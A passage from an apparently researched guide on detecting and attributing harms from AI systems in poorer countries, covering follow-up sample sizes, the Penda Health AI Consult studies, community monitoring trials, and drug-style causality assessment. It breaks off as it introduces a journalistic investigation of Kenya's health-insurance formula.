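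Planners can use the same arithmetic to work out how many people to follow. They must follow about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects 1 in 1,000. The team in Côte d'Ivoire aimed for 15,000 episodes to detect events as rare as 1 in 5,000. In Senegal, no serious event occurred among at least 23,000 children under the two new methods, so Ndiaye and colleagues could rule out rates above about 1 in 7,800.

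Loss to follow-up raises the number. If a fifth of people can't be reached, planners must enrol 3,750 to hear from 3,000. Clustering raises it further. People in one village share a clinic, a mobile signal and perhaps the same official, so the thirtieth person there adds less information than the first. Statisticians multiply the sample by a design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of people who answer in each village, and ρ measures how alike their outcomes are, from 0 (no more alike than strangers') to 1 (identical). With 30 people per village and a ρ of 0.05, the design effect is 2.45.

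| The harm strikes | People who must answer | People to enrol if 20% are lost | The same, with 30 people per village and ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 30 | 38 | 92 |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 375 | 920 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3,750 | 9,200 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 37,500 | 92,000 |

Interviewing ten people in each of 300 villages, instead of 30 in each of 100, reduces the design effect to 1.45 but increases travel costs.

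AI faults may cluster far more than drug reactions do. If one clinic's computers run a faulty version of a program, every patient there gets advice from that version. For such a fault, 3,000 patients at 16 clinics count as little more than 16 observations. Even if none of the 16 clinics had the fault, it could still affect about one in six of all clinics.

Enrolling more people also doesn't correct the bias that arises when harmed people are harder to reach. Suppose 10,000 people are exposed and 10 are harmed. Four-fifths of the unharmed people answer the phone, but only 4 of the 10 harmed people do, because the others are in hospital, have moved away or are too angry to talk. The investigators find 4 cases among about 8,000 people, or 1 in 2,000, which is half the true rate. At the same response rates, starting with 100,000 people would give the same wrong estimate with a smaller margin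 of error.

Investigators can also see a case without recognising it. A severe skin reaction stands out, but people harmed by an AI system's bad medical advice go to hospital with ordinary illnesses. Suppose 4 in 1,000 patients would go to hospital or die within two weeks without the AI, and the AI raises this to 5. The extra harm is still 1 in 1,000, but to have an 80% chance of telling the two rates apart, investigators would need about 70,000 patients with the AI and 70,000 without it, before allowing for clustering or patients lost to follow-up.

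The first row of the table is more encouraging. Drug regulators worry about rare reactions because trials usually catch the common ones before a medicine goes on sale. Nobody runs such trials on most scoring formulas, so a formula that wrongly excludes one poor family in ten could already be in use. Thirty interviews spread over thirty villages would very probably find at least one of those families.

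### How the AI Consult studies followed patients

Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi, uses AI Consult, a tool that reads a clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal, with advice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared almost 40,000 visits in early 2025, about half of them with clinicians who could see the tool. Doctors who read a sample of the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in visits where clinicians had the tool. OpenAI, whose model AI Consult uses, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

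To learn how patients fared, the researchers used the phone calls that Penda routinely makes eight days after a visit. The caller asks whether the patient feels better and whether they have since gone to another clinic or pharmacy. Patients answered after about 39% of visits. Of those who did, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Because so many answers were missing, the researchers treat the result as exploratory.

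The researchers relied on passive reporting to detect serious harm. Any Penda staff member can file a patient safety report, and staff filed 12 during the study, 7 in the AI group and 5 in the other. Two patients had died, one in each group. Reviewers concluded that the tool's advice had not caused harm in any of the cases. In three of them, the tool had failed to suggest something safer, for example when a clinician prescribed a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy.

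A randomised trial at the same network followed patients much more closely. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinicians at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants who did not know which group a patient was in rang each patient on days 3 and 14. If nobody answered, they rang again every day, for weeks if necessary. The trial lost only 90 patients to follow-up. The Gates Foundation funded it, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

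The trial team recorded 33 serious events (27 hospital admissions and 6 deaths). Penda's staff had reported 2 deaths in four times as many visits a few months earlier. The two counts are not fully comparable, because staff report a death only if they hear of it and think it might be related to the patient's care, while the trial team counted every death. But a system that relies on staff to make that connection will miss harms that nobody suspects.

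Independent doctors judged that AI Consult had caused none of the 33 events. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the data are compatible with odds from 45% lower to 8% higher. In the AI group, 14 patients were admitted to hospital or died, compared with 17 in the control group.

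The trial's planners assumed a design effect of 1.5, so the 4,693 patients in the AI group count as about 3,100. That is just enough for a good chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects 1 in 1,000 patients, but far from enough to detect one extra hospital admission per 1,000 on top of the usual number. Simulations suggested that detecting such an increase would take more than 100,000 patients, and the team decided against extending the trial. Agweyu and colleagues warn that finding no difference does not prove that care with the tool is equally safe.

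Even small losses to follow-up matter when events are this rare. The study lost track of 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the control group. Nothing suggests that the missing patients came to harm, but those in the AI group outnumbered the known admissions and deaths four to one.

Reading records is a cheaper way to look for possible harm. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), a panel of Kenyan doctors read 1,469 records from 2024, when clinicians still had to press a button to get the tool's advice. The panel found actively harmful advice in 115 records (7.8%) and judged that clinicians had followed it at least partly in 67 of those. Some of these findings were matters of opinion, and one reviewer supplied 10 of the 37 cases that the panel rated as major. Later checks found no patient who had suffered as a result, but the researchers did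 not contact any patients.

Penda's own quality team had earlier audited 100 randomly chosen cases from the same version and found no harmful advice. By the 3/n rule, the upper bound on the rate of harmful advice is about 3%, well below the 7.8% that the outside panel found. Chance can't plausibly explain the difference, so the two groups were probably judging by different standards. The 3/n rule accounts only for sampling error, so the bound can be too low if the reviewers are lenient.

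Record review and follow-up could work together. A team that can afford 1,000 calls could first call the patients whose clinicians seem to have followed dangerous advice, then a random sample of the rest to catch what the reviewers missed. The team would need to justify the expense, because checking on a patient would probably cost more than the AI did. AI Consult cost about four cents per patient to run in the trial, while two ten-minute calls to each of 3,000 patients would take 1,000 hours of talking.

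### Phones, consent and polite answers

The trial excluded patients who could not or would not take follow-up calls. This keeps the number of patients lost to follow-up low, but it may exclude the people most at risk. Suppose 70% of a clinic's patients have a phone, and 1% of them come to harm, compared with 3% of the rest. The true rate is 1.6%, but a phone survey would give an estimate of 1% no matter how many people were called. Visiting even a small random sample of the patients without phones would reveal the difference.

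Calling works well where people have phones. Ndiaye and colleagues cite a study in Ghana in which phone calls detected slightly more side effects than home visits did. If Akinyi uses a borrowed phone, interviewers can protect her privacy by asking her in advance when to call and what to say if her husband answers.

In Senegal, communities consented to village reporting as a group, but each family had to sign before anyone followed up their child at home. Korom and colleagues relied on Penda's general consent form, which covers research and follow-up calls, and patients had agreed to it at 78% of eligible visits. Because some patients had not consented and others did not answer the calls, the researchers got an answer about the patient's health for fewer than three in ten eligible visits.

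In the trial, patients gave written consent before seeing the clinician. Staff told them that an AI tool would assist clinicians, but nobody told them whether their own clinician had it. A follow-up of the lender's applicants could do the same. Applicants would learn that the study concerns automated decisions, which they are entitled to know, but not which model had scored them, so their opinion of AI could not bias the comparison.

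People may also say what they think the interviewer wants to hear. In Kolda, the worker who asked whether the child had been ill had also brought the drugs, and might be the family's only source of treatment next month. Penda's callers were asking about Penda itself, while the trial used research assistants from outside the company, which is safer. Politeness distorts the results most when interviewers question only exposed people, and less when they put the same questions to a comparison group, because it should then lower both figures by a similar proportion.

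Honest answers can also mislead. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who had received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. The first group had presumably got the medicines they wanted. A satisfaction survey would have counted their visits as successes.

People are less likely to give a merely polite answer when asked about facts than when asked for an opinion. If the lender calls Akinyi to ask whether she is happy with its service, she will probably say yes because she hopes to borrow again. If a university researcher asks how many days last month she had nothing to sell, she can count them.

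## Community monitoring and what its trials found

Community monitoring is the organised checking of a service by the people who depend on it. It brings those people together, whereas an interviewer who phones 3,000 borrowers speaks to each of them alone. If Akinyi met twenty other traders whom the lender had refused, they might notice that most of them borrow a phone, which nobody could learn from a single text message.

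Researchers have tested community monitoring of clinics, roads, forests and wells in large randomised trials. None of those trials involved an AI system, and their results conflict, so it matters why the method worked where it did.

### How the meetings work

Raffler, Posner and Parkerson (2026), in *Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?*, describe a typical programme, which a group of civil society organisations ran around rural health centres in Uganda. Surveyors interviewed households near each centre and visited the centre itself. They then used the answers to make a report card showing how much people used the centre, what they thought of their care, and how both compared with the district average. Local artists drew pictures for residents who could not read.

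On average, about 100 residents came to each village meeting, where they discussed the report card and planned what they could do about it. The staff met separately and made their own plan. Then about 50 residents met with four members of staff and agreed on a list of promises from both sides, which the organisers called a social contract. Facilitators came back every six months to check whether each side had kept its promises.

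Community monitoring can detect faults that nobody in charge knew about, and it can put pressure on staff, who work harder because residents are watching them. Most of the trials measured pressure. In Uganda, surveyors had already found the faults before the first meeting, so the trial could show whether residents acted on bad news, but not whether they would have discovered it themselves. Discovery is the harder part with a hidden AI system. A trial in which residents failed to improve a clinic therefore doesn't settle whether they could find a faulty scoring formula.

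### Clinics in Uganda, Indonesia and Tanzania

The trial that made the method famous also took place in Uganda, in 2004. *Power to the People* (Björkman and Svensson, 2009) describes how local organisations held two rounds of village meetings about public clinics. A year later, residents were more involved in monitoring and the staff seemed to be working harder. Infant mortality had fallen by a third, according to *Can transparency and accountability programs improve health?* (Arkedis, Creighton and colleagues, 2021). Young children also weighed more, and more of them had been vaccinated. The research centre J-PAL lists 75 rural dispensaries for this trial and its follow-up in *Community-Based Monitoring of Primary Healthcare Providers in Uganda*.

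Ten years later, Raffler and colleagues copied the programme as closely as they could on a larger scale. They randomly assigned 187 health centres in 16 districts to have the programme or not, and followed 7,288 households. After 20 months, residents in the programme villages were no more likely to monitor the staff or use the centre, and their children were just as likely to die. The quality of care rose by 0.07 standard deviations and patients' satisfaction by 0.08, both below the 0.2 that researchers conventionally call a small effect. In concrete terms, the centres were 5.9 percentage points less likely to have run out of important drugs in the past three months, and patients were 2.3 points more likely to say someone had explained their diagnosis clearly.

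Low attendance can't explain why the famous trial succeeded and the other did not. In the unsuccessful trial, fewer than a fifth of households in the programme villages had heard of the meetings. But the famous trial also drew only about 150 people per meeting, from areas with some 2,500 households.

Arkedis and colleagues ran the Transparency for Development trials in 200 villages in Indonesia and 200 in Tanzania. Half the villages received the programme. In each of these, a facilitator held six meetings over three months, mostly with a group of about 15 interested residents. The group learned how many local women had antenatal check-ups or gave birth in a clinic, and decided what to do about it. It received no money, equipment or introductions to officials.

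The groups planned 1,139 activities. At the last meeting, participants in 87% of villages said they had finished at least one, so an evaluator who relied on that meeting would have reported success in most villages. But interviews at the time suggest that the groups had achieved what they wanted in about 45% of villages. A year and a half later, former participants could name a specific improvement in only 35% of villages. They could name two improvements in 14% of the Indonesian villages and 4% of the Tanzanian ones.

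At the same point, surveyors interviewed about 12,000 women who had recently given birth. They found no average effect on the care the women received, their babies' growth or the women's belief that they could influence local services. According to Harvard Ash Center's *Transparency for Development*, people who had attended the meetings became more confident that they could make a difference, but their neighbours did not.

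Raffler and colleagues compared these trials with two similar ones in India and Sierra Leone and ranked all six by under-five mortality at the start of each trial.

| Trial and starting year | Deaths under five per 1,000 births | More pressure from residents? | More use of clinics? | Better care? | Fewer child deaths? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, 2015 | 28 | No | No | No | Not reported |
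| Tanzania, 2015 | 59 | No | No | No | Not reported |
| Uganda, 2014 | 59 | No | No | Yes | No |
| Uttar Pradesh, India, 2016 | 78 | Not reported | Yes | Not reported | No |
| Uganda, 2004 | 117 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sierra Leone, 2012 | 145 | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The entry for India is uncertain, because Raffler and colleagues say elsewhere in the article that the trial reduced child deaths. The pressure column is clearer. Of the five trials that measured whether residents pressed staff harder, only Björkman and Svensson's found that they did, although the meetings were held to create that pressure. When care improved in the later Ugandan trial, staff seem to have reacted to the report card or to the visitors who brought it.

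### Auditors and villagers on Javanese roads

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) directly compared monitoring by residents with monitoring by professional inspectors in Indonesia's village road programme. The study covered 608 villages in Java that were each about to surface a dirt road with a government grant, typically about $8,800. In each village, an elected committee bought the stone, hired the workers, and then had to explain its spending at three public meetings.

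Olken told a random selection of villages that government auditors would definitely inspect their project, when the usual chance was about 4%. In another random selection of villages, his team handed out 300 or 500 written invitations to the public meetings, because Javanese villagers consider it rude to turn up uninvited and the village head normally decides whom to invite. In some of these villages, the invitation came with an anonymous comment form.

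To find out how much money had gone missing, engineers dug ten holes in each finished road and measured the sand, rock and gravel. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken then compared the estimated cost with the committee's accounts and found that, on average, about 24% of the money was unaccounted for. That figure excludes ordinary losses, such as sand blowing off trucks, which he estimated by building four short test roads honestly.

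The certainty of an audit reduced the missing share from 27.7% to 19.2%. With the invitations and comment forms, the share was 1.5 to 3 percentage points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The invitations raised attendance by about 40%, and the number of villagers who were not officials or local notables rose from 16 to 29. People returned about 140 completed comment forms per meeting. Corruption came up somewhat more often, but still at only about 7% of meetings. Even with comment forms, few meetings took serious action such as replacing a supplier or asking for the money back.

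The audits still relied on a village meeting, where the auditors had to read their findings aloud. Prosecutions were rare, so committee members mainly risked being embarrassed in front of their neighbours, having to return the money and losing future grants. Olken's engineers took their measurements before the final round of audits, so the committees were reacting largely to the prospect of exposure. The experiment therefore compares villagers who expect an expert's findings with villagers who must find the evidence themselves.

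An audit cost about $335 per village. Olken estimated that the benefits, mainly a road that lasts longer, exceeded all the costs by about $245.

### What residents could see for themselves

A second analysis of the same villages, *Corruption Perceptions vs. Corruption Reality* (Olken, 2009), comes closest to testing detection. Surveyors asked 3,691 villagers how likely it was that someone had diverted money from the road project. The answers were only weakly related to how much money was missing. Where 10% more was missing, a villager was only 0.8% more likely to suspect any corruption.

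Villagers noticed when the committee claimed to have paid too much for materials, but not when it claimed to have bought more than it used. Many villagers know roughly what a truckload of sand costs, but finding out how many truckloads are in a kilometre of road requires digging it up and calculating the volume. Nearly all the theft came from inflating quantities rather than prices. Olken suggests that officials hid the theft where villagers were least likely to find it, and concludes that effective monitoring needs specialists who can detect several kinds of fraud.

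Suspicion was also a poor guide to which villages had a problem. People in ethnically mixed villages suspected more corruption, although less money was missing there. They trusted their neighbours less and went to more monitoring meetings, which may be why the committees stole less. About 9% of those interviewed would not answer the question about the road or said they didn't know, and the interviewers thought many of them were uncomfortable saying there was corruption. An analyst who mapped AI harm by asking villagers whether they trust the benefits office could send investigators to the places where people are most watchful.

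Ugandans also seem to have overestimated how much they could see. In villages without the programme, about 73% of households told Raffler and colleagues' surveyors that the community would find out if a health worker missed work. On unannounced visits to health centres, surveyors found 29% of the staff present. Some of the absent staff may have been off duty, and residents may have known about the absences but regarded them as normal. The programme left residents slightly less sure that they would notice a lazy health worker, perhaps because the report cards had shown them how much they had been missing.

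In trials on shared natural resources, residents collected the evidence themselves. *Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts* (Slough, Rubenson and colleagues, 2021) combines coordinated experiments in Brazil, China, Costa Rica, Liberia, Peru and Uganda, covering 747 communities, 400 of which introduced monitoring. According to Purohit's brief of the same title for EGAP, the research network behind the trials, local organisations trained and paid residents to check a forest, well or stream and report every month or quarter for at least a year. The reports went to neighbours through leaflets or meetings, and in most countries also to whoever managed the resource.

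Researchers tested whether community monitoring worked using physical measurements, including those made by engineers and laboratories. Communities with monitors cut down less forest, used less water or polluted it less, although the effects were modest. Residents also knew more about the state of the resource and were more satisfied with it. Their willingness to help protect it did not change consistently, rising in Liberia and falling in Peru.

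In five of the six countries, at least 80% of the communities kept up the monitoring in every quarter. The exception was Brazil, where the monitors had to track groundwater, which nobody can see, and the sensors did not work in every community. The local partners there also had fewer people in the field. *Understanding uptake of community groundwater monitoring in rural Brazil* reports that communities were also less likely to take up monitoring when their leaders or residents found it hard to coordinate.

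### Why the results differ

Whether residents can see a fault explains part of the pattern, including the invisible truckloads in Java and probably some of the trouble in Brazil. But people did not always act on the faults they could see. In Java, the extra invitations reduced the share of wages that went missing by 14 to 22 percentage points but did not reduce losses on materials, even though villagers' suspicions matched the markups on materials better than they matched the missing wages.

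Olken's explanation is that workers came to the meetings to fight for their own pay. A better road benefits everyone a little, so each villager can leave it to others to argue for one. The effect on wages was smaller where more of the workers came from outside the village and could not attend. This fits his explanation, but he did not randomise where workers came from.

People have more reason to speak up when they know exactly what they are owed. Arkedis and colleagues cite a trial in Indonesia in which villagers told about their entitlement to subsidised rice received 26% more of the subsidy. A household can compare the amount of rice it was promised with the amount it received, without knowing what happened to any missing rice.

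Staff also have to be able to correct the fault. In the later Ugandan trial, the clearest improvements were in privacy, explanations and the supply of drugs. Nurses can close a door, explain a diagnosis and send the drug order in on time, but they can't hire a colleague or raise their own pay. When the shelf is empty, staff can always blame the government, sometimes correctly, because residents can't easily tell whether the government failed to deliver the medicine or somebody at the centre sold it. Most households (88%) thought such sales were an important reason for poor care.

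Many of the groups in Indonesia and Tanzania avoided this argument by trying to change their neighbours instead. In 93.5% of the villages, they planned to spread knowledge, for example by visiting pregnant women. In 28% they planned to get more drugs or supplies, and in 17.5% more staff. The forest and water trials had an advantage because in Liberia and the Ugandan forest sites, the residents themselves were cutting down the trees and could stop.

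Raffler and colleagues explain the trials' different results mainly by how bad conditions were at the start. In their table, clinic use rose only in the places with the highest child mortality, and these include the sites of the two trials that reduced deaths. Sick children gain a lot from reaching a clinic if they would otherwise have stayed at home. In their own trial, deaths fell in the areas where children had been dying at the start. Slough and colleagues similarly found the largest effects where people were overusing a resource most.

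This is plausible but far from certain. The six trials, in five countries, differ in many ways besides child mortality, and a result in one subgroup among many can arise by chance. Arkedis and colleagues checked whether their programme worked better where health care had been worse, and found no consistent difference. Tanzania and Uganda also started from the same mortality rate, but care improved only in the Ugandan trial.

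The evidence on local capture is better, because Olken randomized who handed out the comment forms. In some villages schoolchildren took them home, and in others the neighbourhood heads distributed them. Sending the forms through schools reduced missing money by roughly 5 to 9 percentage points, about as much as the threat of an audit, though the estimate is less precise. Sending them through the heads did not reduce missing money, and those forms came back with more favourable ratings even though more money was missing in those villages. The heads had evidently given them to people who would be polite.

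Outside sanctions seem to matter as well. In Uganda, the programme's effect on the quality of care was nearly twice as large where local government health officials came to the meetings. Unlike residents, these officials can discipline staff. But they chose which meetings to attend, and may have gone where the staff were already more cooperative. The Javanese audits are stronger evidence because Olken assigned them at random.

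Audits also have weaknesses. The auditors found violations in 90% of the villages they visited, but most were paperwork faults, and almost none would have supported a prosecution. Relatives of the project head were also 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road in audited villages, where about 30% of all households had such work. Committee members who could no longer take as much money may have given their families jobs instead.

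Only the audits and the route of the comment forms were assigned at random, so the case for outside checks and for keeping local officials away from the forms is stronger than the case for choosing the poorest places. An organiser can also decide whether to use outside checks and who handles the forms.

### Social audits and HIV monitors

Some communities monitor services permanently, not just during a trial. India's rural employment law of 2005 promised every rural household up to 100 days of paid work a year and required village assemblies to audit the projects. In a typical social audit, trained residents collect the attendance registers and payment records and go door to door, asking each labourer whether the recorded days and wages are right. They also visit the worksite, then read out their findings at a public hearing with officials present.

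Audit teams have found people on the register who never worked, wages that labourers never received, and ponds that were recorded but never dug. A labourer alone could not have identified the people who never worked, because each labourer knows only their own days, but the auditors can because the law gives them the register. The method works less well for materials, because a team would still need somebody like Olken's engineers to measure how much stone is in the road. Even when an audit finds missing money, nobody is repaid until an official recovers it.

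In community-led monitoring of HIV services, people living with HIV, or members of high-risk groups such as sex workers, return to the same clinics every few months and ask patients and managers the same questions. In South Africa, organisations of people living with HIV run a programme called Ritshidze. Its monitors have recorded medicine shortages, long waits, hostile staff, and clinics that turned patients away for lacking a transfer letter.

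Repeating the checks across clinics lets monitors find patterns that they could not see from a single village meeting. If one clinic has run out of a drug, its manager may have forgotten to order it, but if twenty clinics in a district have run out in the same month, the fault is probably in the supply chain. The monitors can then raise it with the health department rather than with a nurse. They also know from their own treatment what to ask about, such as a separate queue that reveals who has HIV.

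These examples show what the two methods can find, but not how much they miss. Measuring that would require checking the same registers or clinics independently and comparing the results, as Olken did with the roads.

### Which AI harms could neighbours find together?

A community can find an AI harm if the harm is common in one place and people there are willing to talk about it and able to compare their experiences. Victims of deepfakes may not be willing to talk. The examples below are invented.

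| Harm | Could a village meeting find it? |
|---|---|
| A new benefits formula wrongly cuts off 10 of the village's 100 poorest families | Very likely, since neighbours know who lost the benefit and who is still poor |
| A farming chatbot recommends planting three weeks too early | Probably, if some farmers ignored the advice and harvested more |
| A lender's model refuses nearly everyone who shares a phone | Possibly, if somebody asks about phones |
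| A clinic's program fails to refer 1 in 1,000 pregnant women who need hospital care | No, because a village with 40 pregnancies a year would wait decades for a case |
| A lender's model approves 57% of people who share a phone and 60% of everyone else | No |

Benefit cuts suit community monitoring best. Each family has a strong personal reason to attend, as the Javanese workers did, and people can see their neighbours' roofs and know who has lost a job. They can also point out families who receive the benefit without needing it, an error those families will never complain about. But these reports are easy to abuse. A village head's friends may falsely call a rival's family rich, so an organiser would want to check some of the accusations by visiting the households.

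Bad advice is harder to recognise, because a poor harvest has many possible causes. If every farmer in the valley followed the same chatbot, they have no other harvests to compare with theirs, and at the meeting they will probably blame the rain. The organiser could invite farmers from the next valley or bring the official planting calendar. A wrong answer about a benefit deadline is easier to catch, because somebody can bring the printed rules and check it.

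A community meeting can't reliably detect a small bias in credit scores, even if residents cooperate fully. Suppose the lender approves 57% of applicants who share a phone and 60% of the rest, and 50 applicants from each group come to a meeting and answer honestly. The expected difference between the groups is only 1.5 approvals, and in about a third of such meetings, the applicants who share a phone would appear to do better by chance. Investigators would need about 4,200 applicants from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which calls for a statistical audit of the lender's records.

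Akinyi's case lies between these extremes. If the model refuses nine in ten people who share a phone and three in ten of the others, twenty traders could see the difference in an afternoon. But they would have to think to ask who owned the phone. People at a meeting are more likely to compare their stall sizes, past repayments, or connections at the lender's office. Many traits that a model uses, such as the time of day a person tops up their phone credit, would never come up.

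A facilitator could help by bringing a list of the information the lender collects, much as India's social auditors bring the register. For a benefits formula, this would be a printout for each household showing its database record. A family that sees "motorcycle: yes" next to its name can correct the entry without knowing anything about AI. Some families will not want their details read aloud, so they should see the printout in private and decide what to share.

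Pressure on local staff will probably achieve even less than it did in the Ugandan clinics, because neither a welfare clerk nor a village complaint committee can change the formula. The people who maintain the formula would take the same findings more seriously if they came from many villages, since a pattern across a district, like the drug shortages at twenty clinics, is hard to dismiss as one clerk's mistake.

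To test how well a community meeting detects errors, investigators could first work out independently which of 500 households qualify for the benefit. This would be a better test of detection than copying the clinic trials, which would mean writing a report card and waiting to see whether the benefits office improved. If the investigators find 30 families whom the formula wrongly excluded and residents then name 21 of them at the meeting, the meeting has detected 70% of the errors. The other nine families are worth visiting because they may not have been invited.

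## Showing that an AI system caused the harm

Finding 30 wrongly excluded families does not prove that the benefits formula was at fault. A surveyor may have entered the wrong roof type, or a clerk may have ignored a correct score. Someone still has to show that the system caused the harm, and the people affected often can't, because they don't know a system was involved.

In an invented case, Halima is eight months pregnant and tells Juma, her village health worker, that she has a bad headache and swollen feet. Juma types this into an advice app in Swahili. The app answers that swelling is normal in late pregnancy and that she should rest, and Juma passes this on. Two days later Halima has a seizure and spends a week in hospital. She and the baby survive. Halima never saw the app, so if anyone asks her what happened, she will say that Juma told her to rest.

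### Recording first and judging later

As in the malaria follow-ups, drug-safety staff would first record Halima's seizure "without judgement on its causality", in the words of a WHO handbook on tuberculosis medicines available from the Stop TB Partnership. They would not ask her what caused it, and they would call it an adverse drug reaction only once somebody had established a causal link.

The person on the spot often can't tell a drug reaction from the illness, as *Pharmacovigilance of antimalarial treatment in Africa* points out for malaria drugs. The handbook also treats every judgement of a single case as provisional, because a firm opinion may have to wait for similar reports or new research. It keeps even the events that reviewers think the drug probably didn't cause, in case they matter later. According to Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Clinical assessment*, identifying a safety signal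 typically takes more than one report. To assess a series of reports, the centre uses criteria that the statistician Austin Bradford Hill published in 1965, such as how strong the link is and whether it appears in different places.

So the first record of Halima's case can be one line about a seizure on 5 June, two days after a health worker advised rest, and it doesn't have to mention an app.

### Six possible verdicts

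A reviewer later puts each event into one of the six categories of the WHO-UMC system, named after the WHO and the Uppsala centre. The table follows the handbook's version.

| Category | What the reviewer must know |
|---|---|
| Certain | The timing fits, no other illness or drug explains the event, the patient recovered after stopping the drug, and the event came back when the patient took the drug again |
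| Probable | The same, except that the patient did not take the drug again or nobody knows the result |
| Possible | The timing fits, but something else could explain the event, or nobody knows what happened after the patient stopped the drug |
| Unlikely | The timing makes a link improbable, or stopping the drug made no difference when it should have |
| Unclassified | Too little to judge yet, but more information is coming |
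| Unassessable | Too little or contradictory information, and nobody can add to it |

Under the rules, a case can't be rated certain or probable without the date the event began. A death can't be rated above "possible" either, because nobody can see whether the patient would have recovered without the drug. A low rating therefore often reflects a poor record or a death, and gives little evidence of how dangerous the drug is.

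Manjhi, Singh and Kumar (2024) explain in *Causality, Severity, Preventability and Predictability Assessments Scales for Adverse Drug Reactions* that reviewers also disagree with each other, especially when information is missing. The main alternative, the Naranjo scale, is meant to reduce the room for opinion by giving points for the answers to ten questions. A total of nine or more means the drug definitely caused the reaction. Manjhi and colleagues found that no method has become the accepted standard.

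### Asking the same questions about software

The drug questions need some changes before they fit an AI system. An investigator could ask four things:

1. Did anyone use the system in this case, and which version?
2. Did the harm follow the system's output?
3. Would a different input, or a person deciding without the system, have led to a different outcome?
4. What else could explain the harm?

In Halima's case, the app's log is enough to answer the first question, because it shows that Juma's phone sent a message to version 4.1 on the morning of 3 June.

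To answer the second question, the investigator has to write down exactly which harm the app is suspected of causing before checking the dates, because bad advice often does harm by letting an existing problem get worse. Halima's headache began on 1 June, before Juma opened the app, and under the handbook a drug would be an unlikely cause of anything that began before the first tablet. But nobody thinks the app caused Halima's illness. The app may have delayed her treatment by two days, and that delay did come after the advice.

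The third question is easier to answer for software than for drugs. Giving a patient the same medicine again isn't always safe, but investigators can send Juma's message to version 4.1 as often as they like without hurting anyone. They need to send it many times because the answers can vary. Suppose they send it 100 times, and the app recommends rest 80 times. When they send the same message in English, it recommends the hospital 95 times. The app evidently handles this problem worse in Swahili. The investigators also describe the case to 20 health workers who don't use the app, and 14 say they would have sent Halima to the hospital.

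The answer to the fourth question is complicated by an omission: Halima had told Juma that her vision was blurred, but Juma left this out of the message. When the message includes the blurred vision, the app recommends the hospital 98 times in 100, even in Swahili. The advice would therefore very probably have been right if the message had been fuller, or if the app had handled Swahili better. Both the omission and the app's weakness contributed, and neither excuses the other.

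It is still uncertain whether better advice would have prevented the seizure. Suppose a good app would have recommended the hospital with a probability of 95%, Juma would have passed this on with a probability of 90%, Halima would have found the fare with a probability of 70%, and treatment would then have worked with a probability of 60%. If each figure assumes that the step before it happened, the chance that all four happen is

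0.95 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.60 ≈ 0.36

The advice was plainly wrong, but better advice would probably not have prevented Halima's seizure. A reviewer should record separately that the app certainly gives dangerous advice in reply to this message and that the advice may have caused the seizure. The first finding is enough for the developer to know that the app must change, though Halima would need the second if she wanted compensation.

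The gap between a proven fault and a proven case also appears when many people are harmed. In the follow-up of Akinyi's lender, stall closures rose from 60 to 110 per 1,000 applicants after the new scoring model came in. If the applicants before and after the change were otherwise alike and the new model saved nobody's stall, the share of the 110 closures that it caused is

(110 − 60) / 110 ≈ 45%

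The model then caused about 50 of the 110 stall closures. But a trader who knew only these totals could not show that the model more likely than not caused hers. A system of redress that requires proof in each case would therefore compensate none of the 110 traders.

### Notices, registers and logs

The investigators could examine Halima's case only because somebody thought of the app. Three kinds of record would make investigators less dependent on luck.

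A notice tells people that a system played a part in their case. One more sentence in Akinyi's text message could have done this. Juma could write the app's name and the date on Halima's antenatal card, where a hospital doctor would see them. A good notice also lists the facts the system used, so people can correct any that are wrong. Amnesty International (2024), which studied a welfare system in India, recommends that governments explain how a new system works, what criteria it uses and how to appeal, in accessible formats and in people's own languages.

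Many people will not understand or keep a notice, so someone else must be able to connect the harm to the AI system for them. A public register can help by listing the systems in use, what each one decides, who runs it and when each version started. A paralegal with a dozen complaints about one lender from the same spring could use the register to find that the lender changed its model on 1 March. Without the dates, the register would be of little help because it would show only that the lender uses a model.

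Where no register of AI systems exists, investigators have to compile their own. For *How to hold algorithms accountable in India*, Rebelo (2025) interviewed journalists and researchers who had done this and found that tenders, bids and company press releases often show that an agency has bought a system. Deals made through a memorandum of understanding can stay hidden. India's right-to-information law helps because people can use it to request information from village councils as well as ministries.

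A decision log records what went into the system, what came out, the version, the time, and whether a person followed the output. The investigators used one in Halima's case. The operator must also keep the old versions, because investigators can't test a log entry from version 4.1 if the developer has deleted that version. These logs contain intimate details about people's health and money, so an operator should let investigators examine them under supervision instead of publishing them.

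### How journalists rebuilt Kenya's health-insurance formula

A case in Kenya shows how much outsiders can establish without any of these records. In October 2024 the country replaced its public health insurer with the Social Health Authority. Informal workers could previously choose to join for a flat 500 shillings a month. Joining is now compulsory, and households pay 2.75% of their income, with a minimum of 300 shillings (about $2.30) a month.

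About 83% of workers are in the informal economy, so the government doesn't know most people's incomes and estimates them with a proxy means test. People answer questions about things like their roof, toilet, radio and schooling, often with help from a volunteer health worker, and the system uses the answers to estimate their income and calculate their bill. In March 2024 the government published the mathematical form of the test, but didn't say which household traits it uses.

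Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom based in Europe, worked with the Kenyan outlet Africa Uncensored and The Guardian for more than ten months to find out how well the test works. They published their results in May 2026. Lighthouse Reports gives the method in detail:

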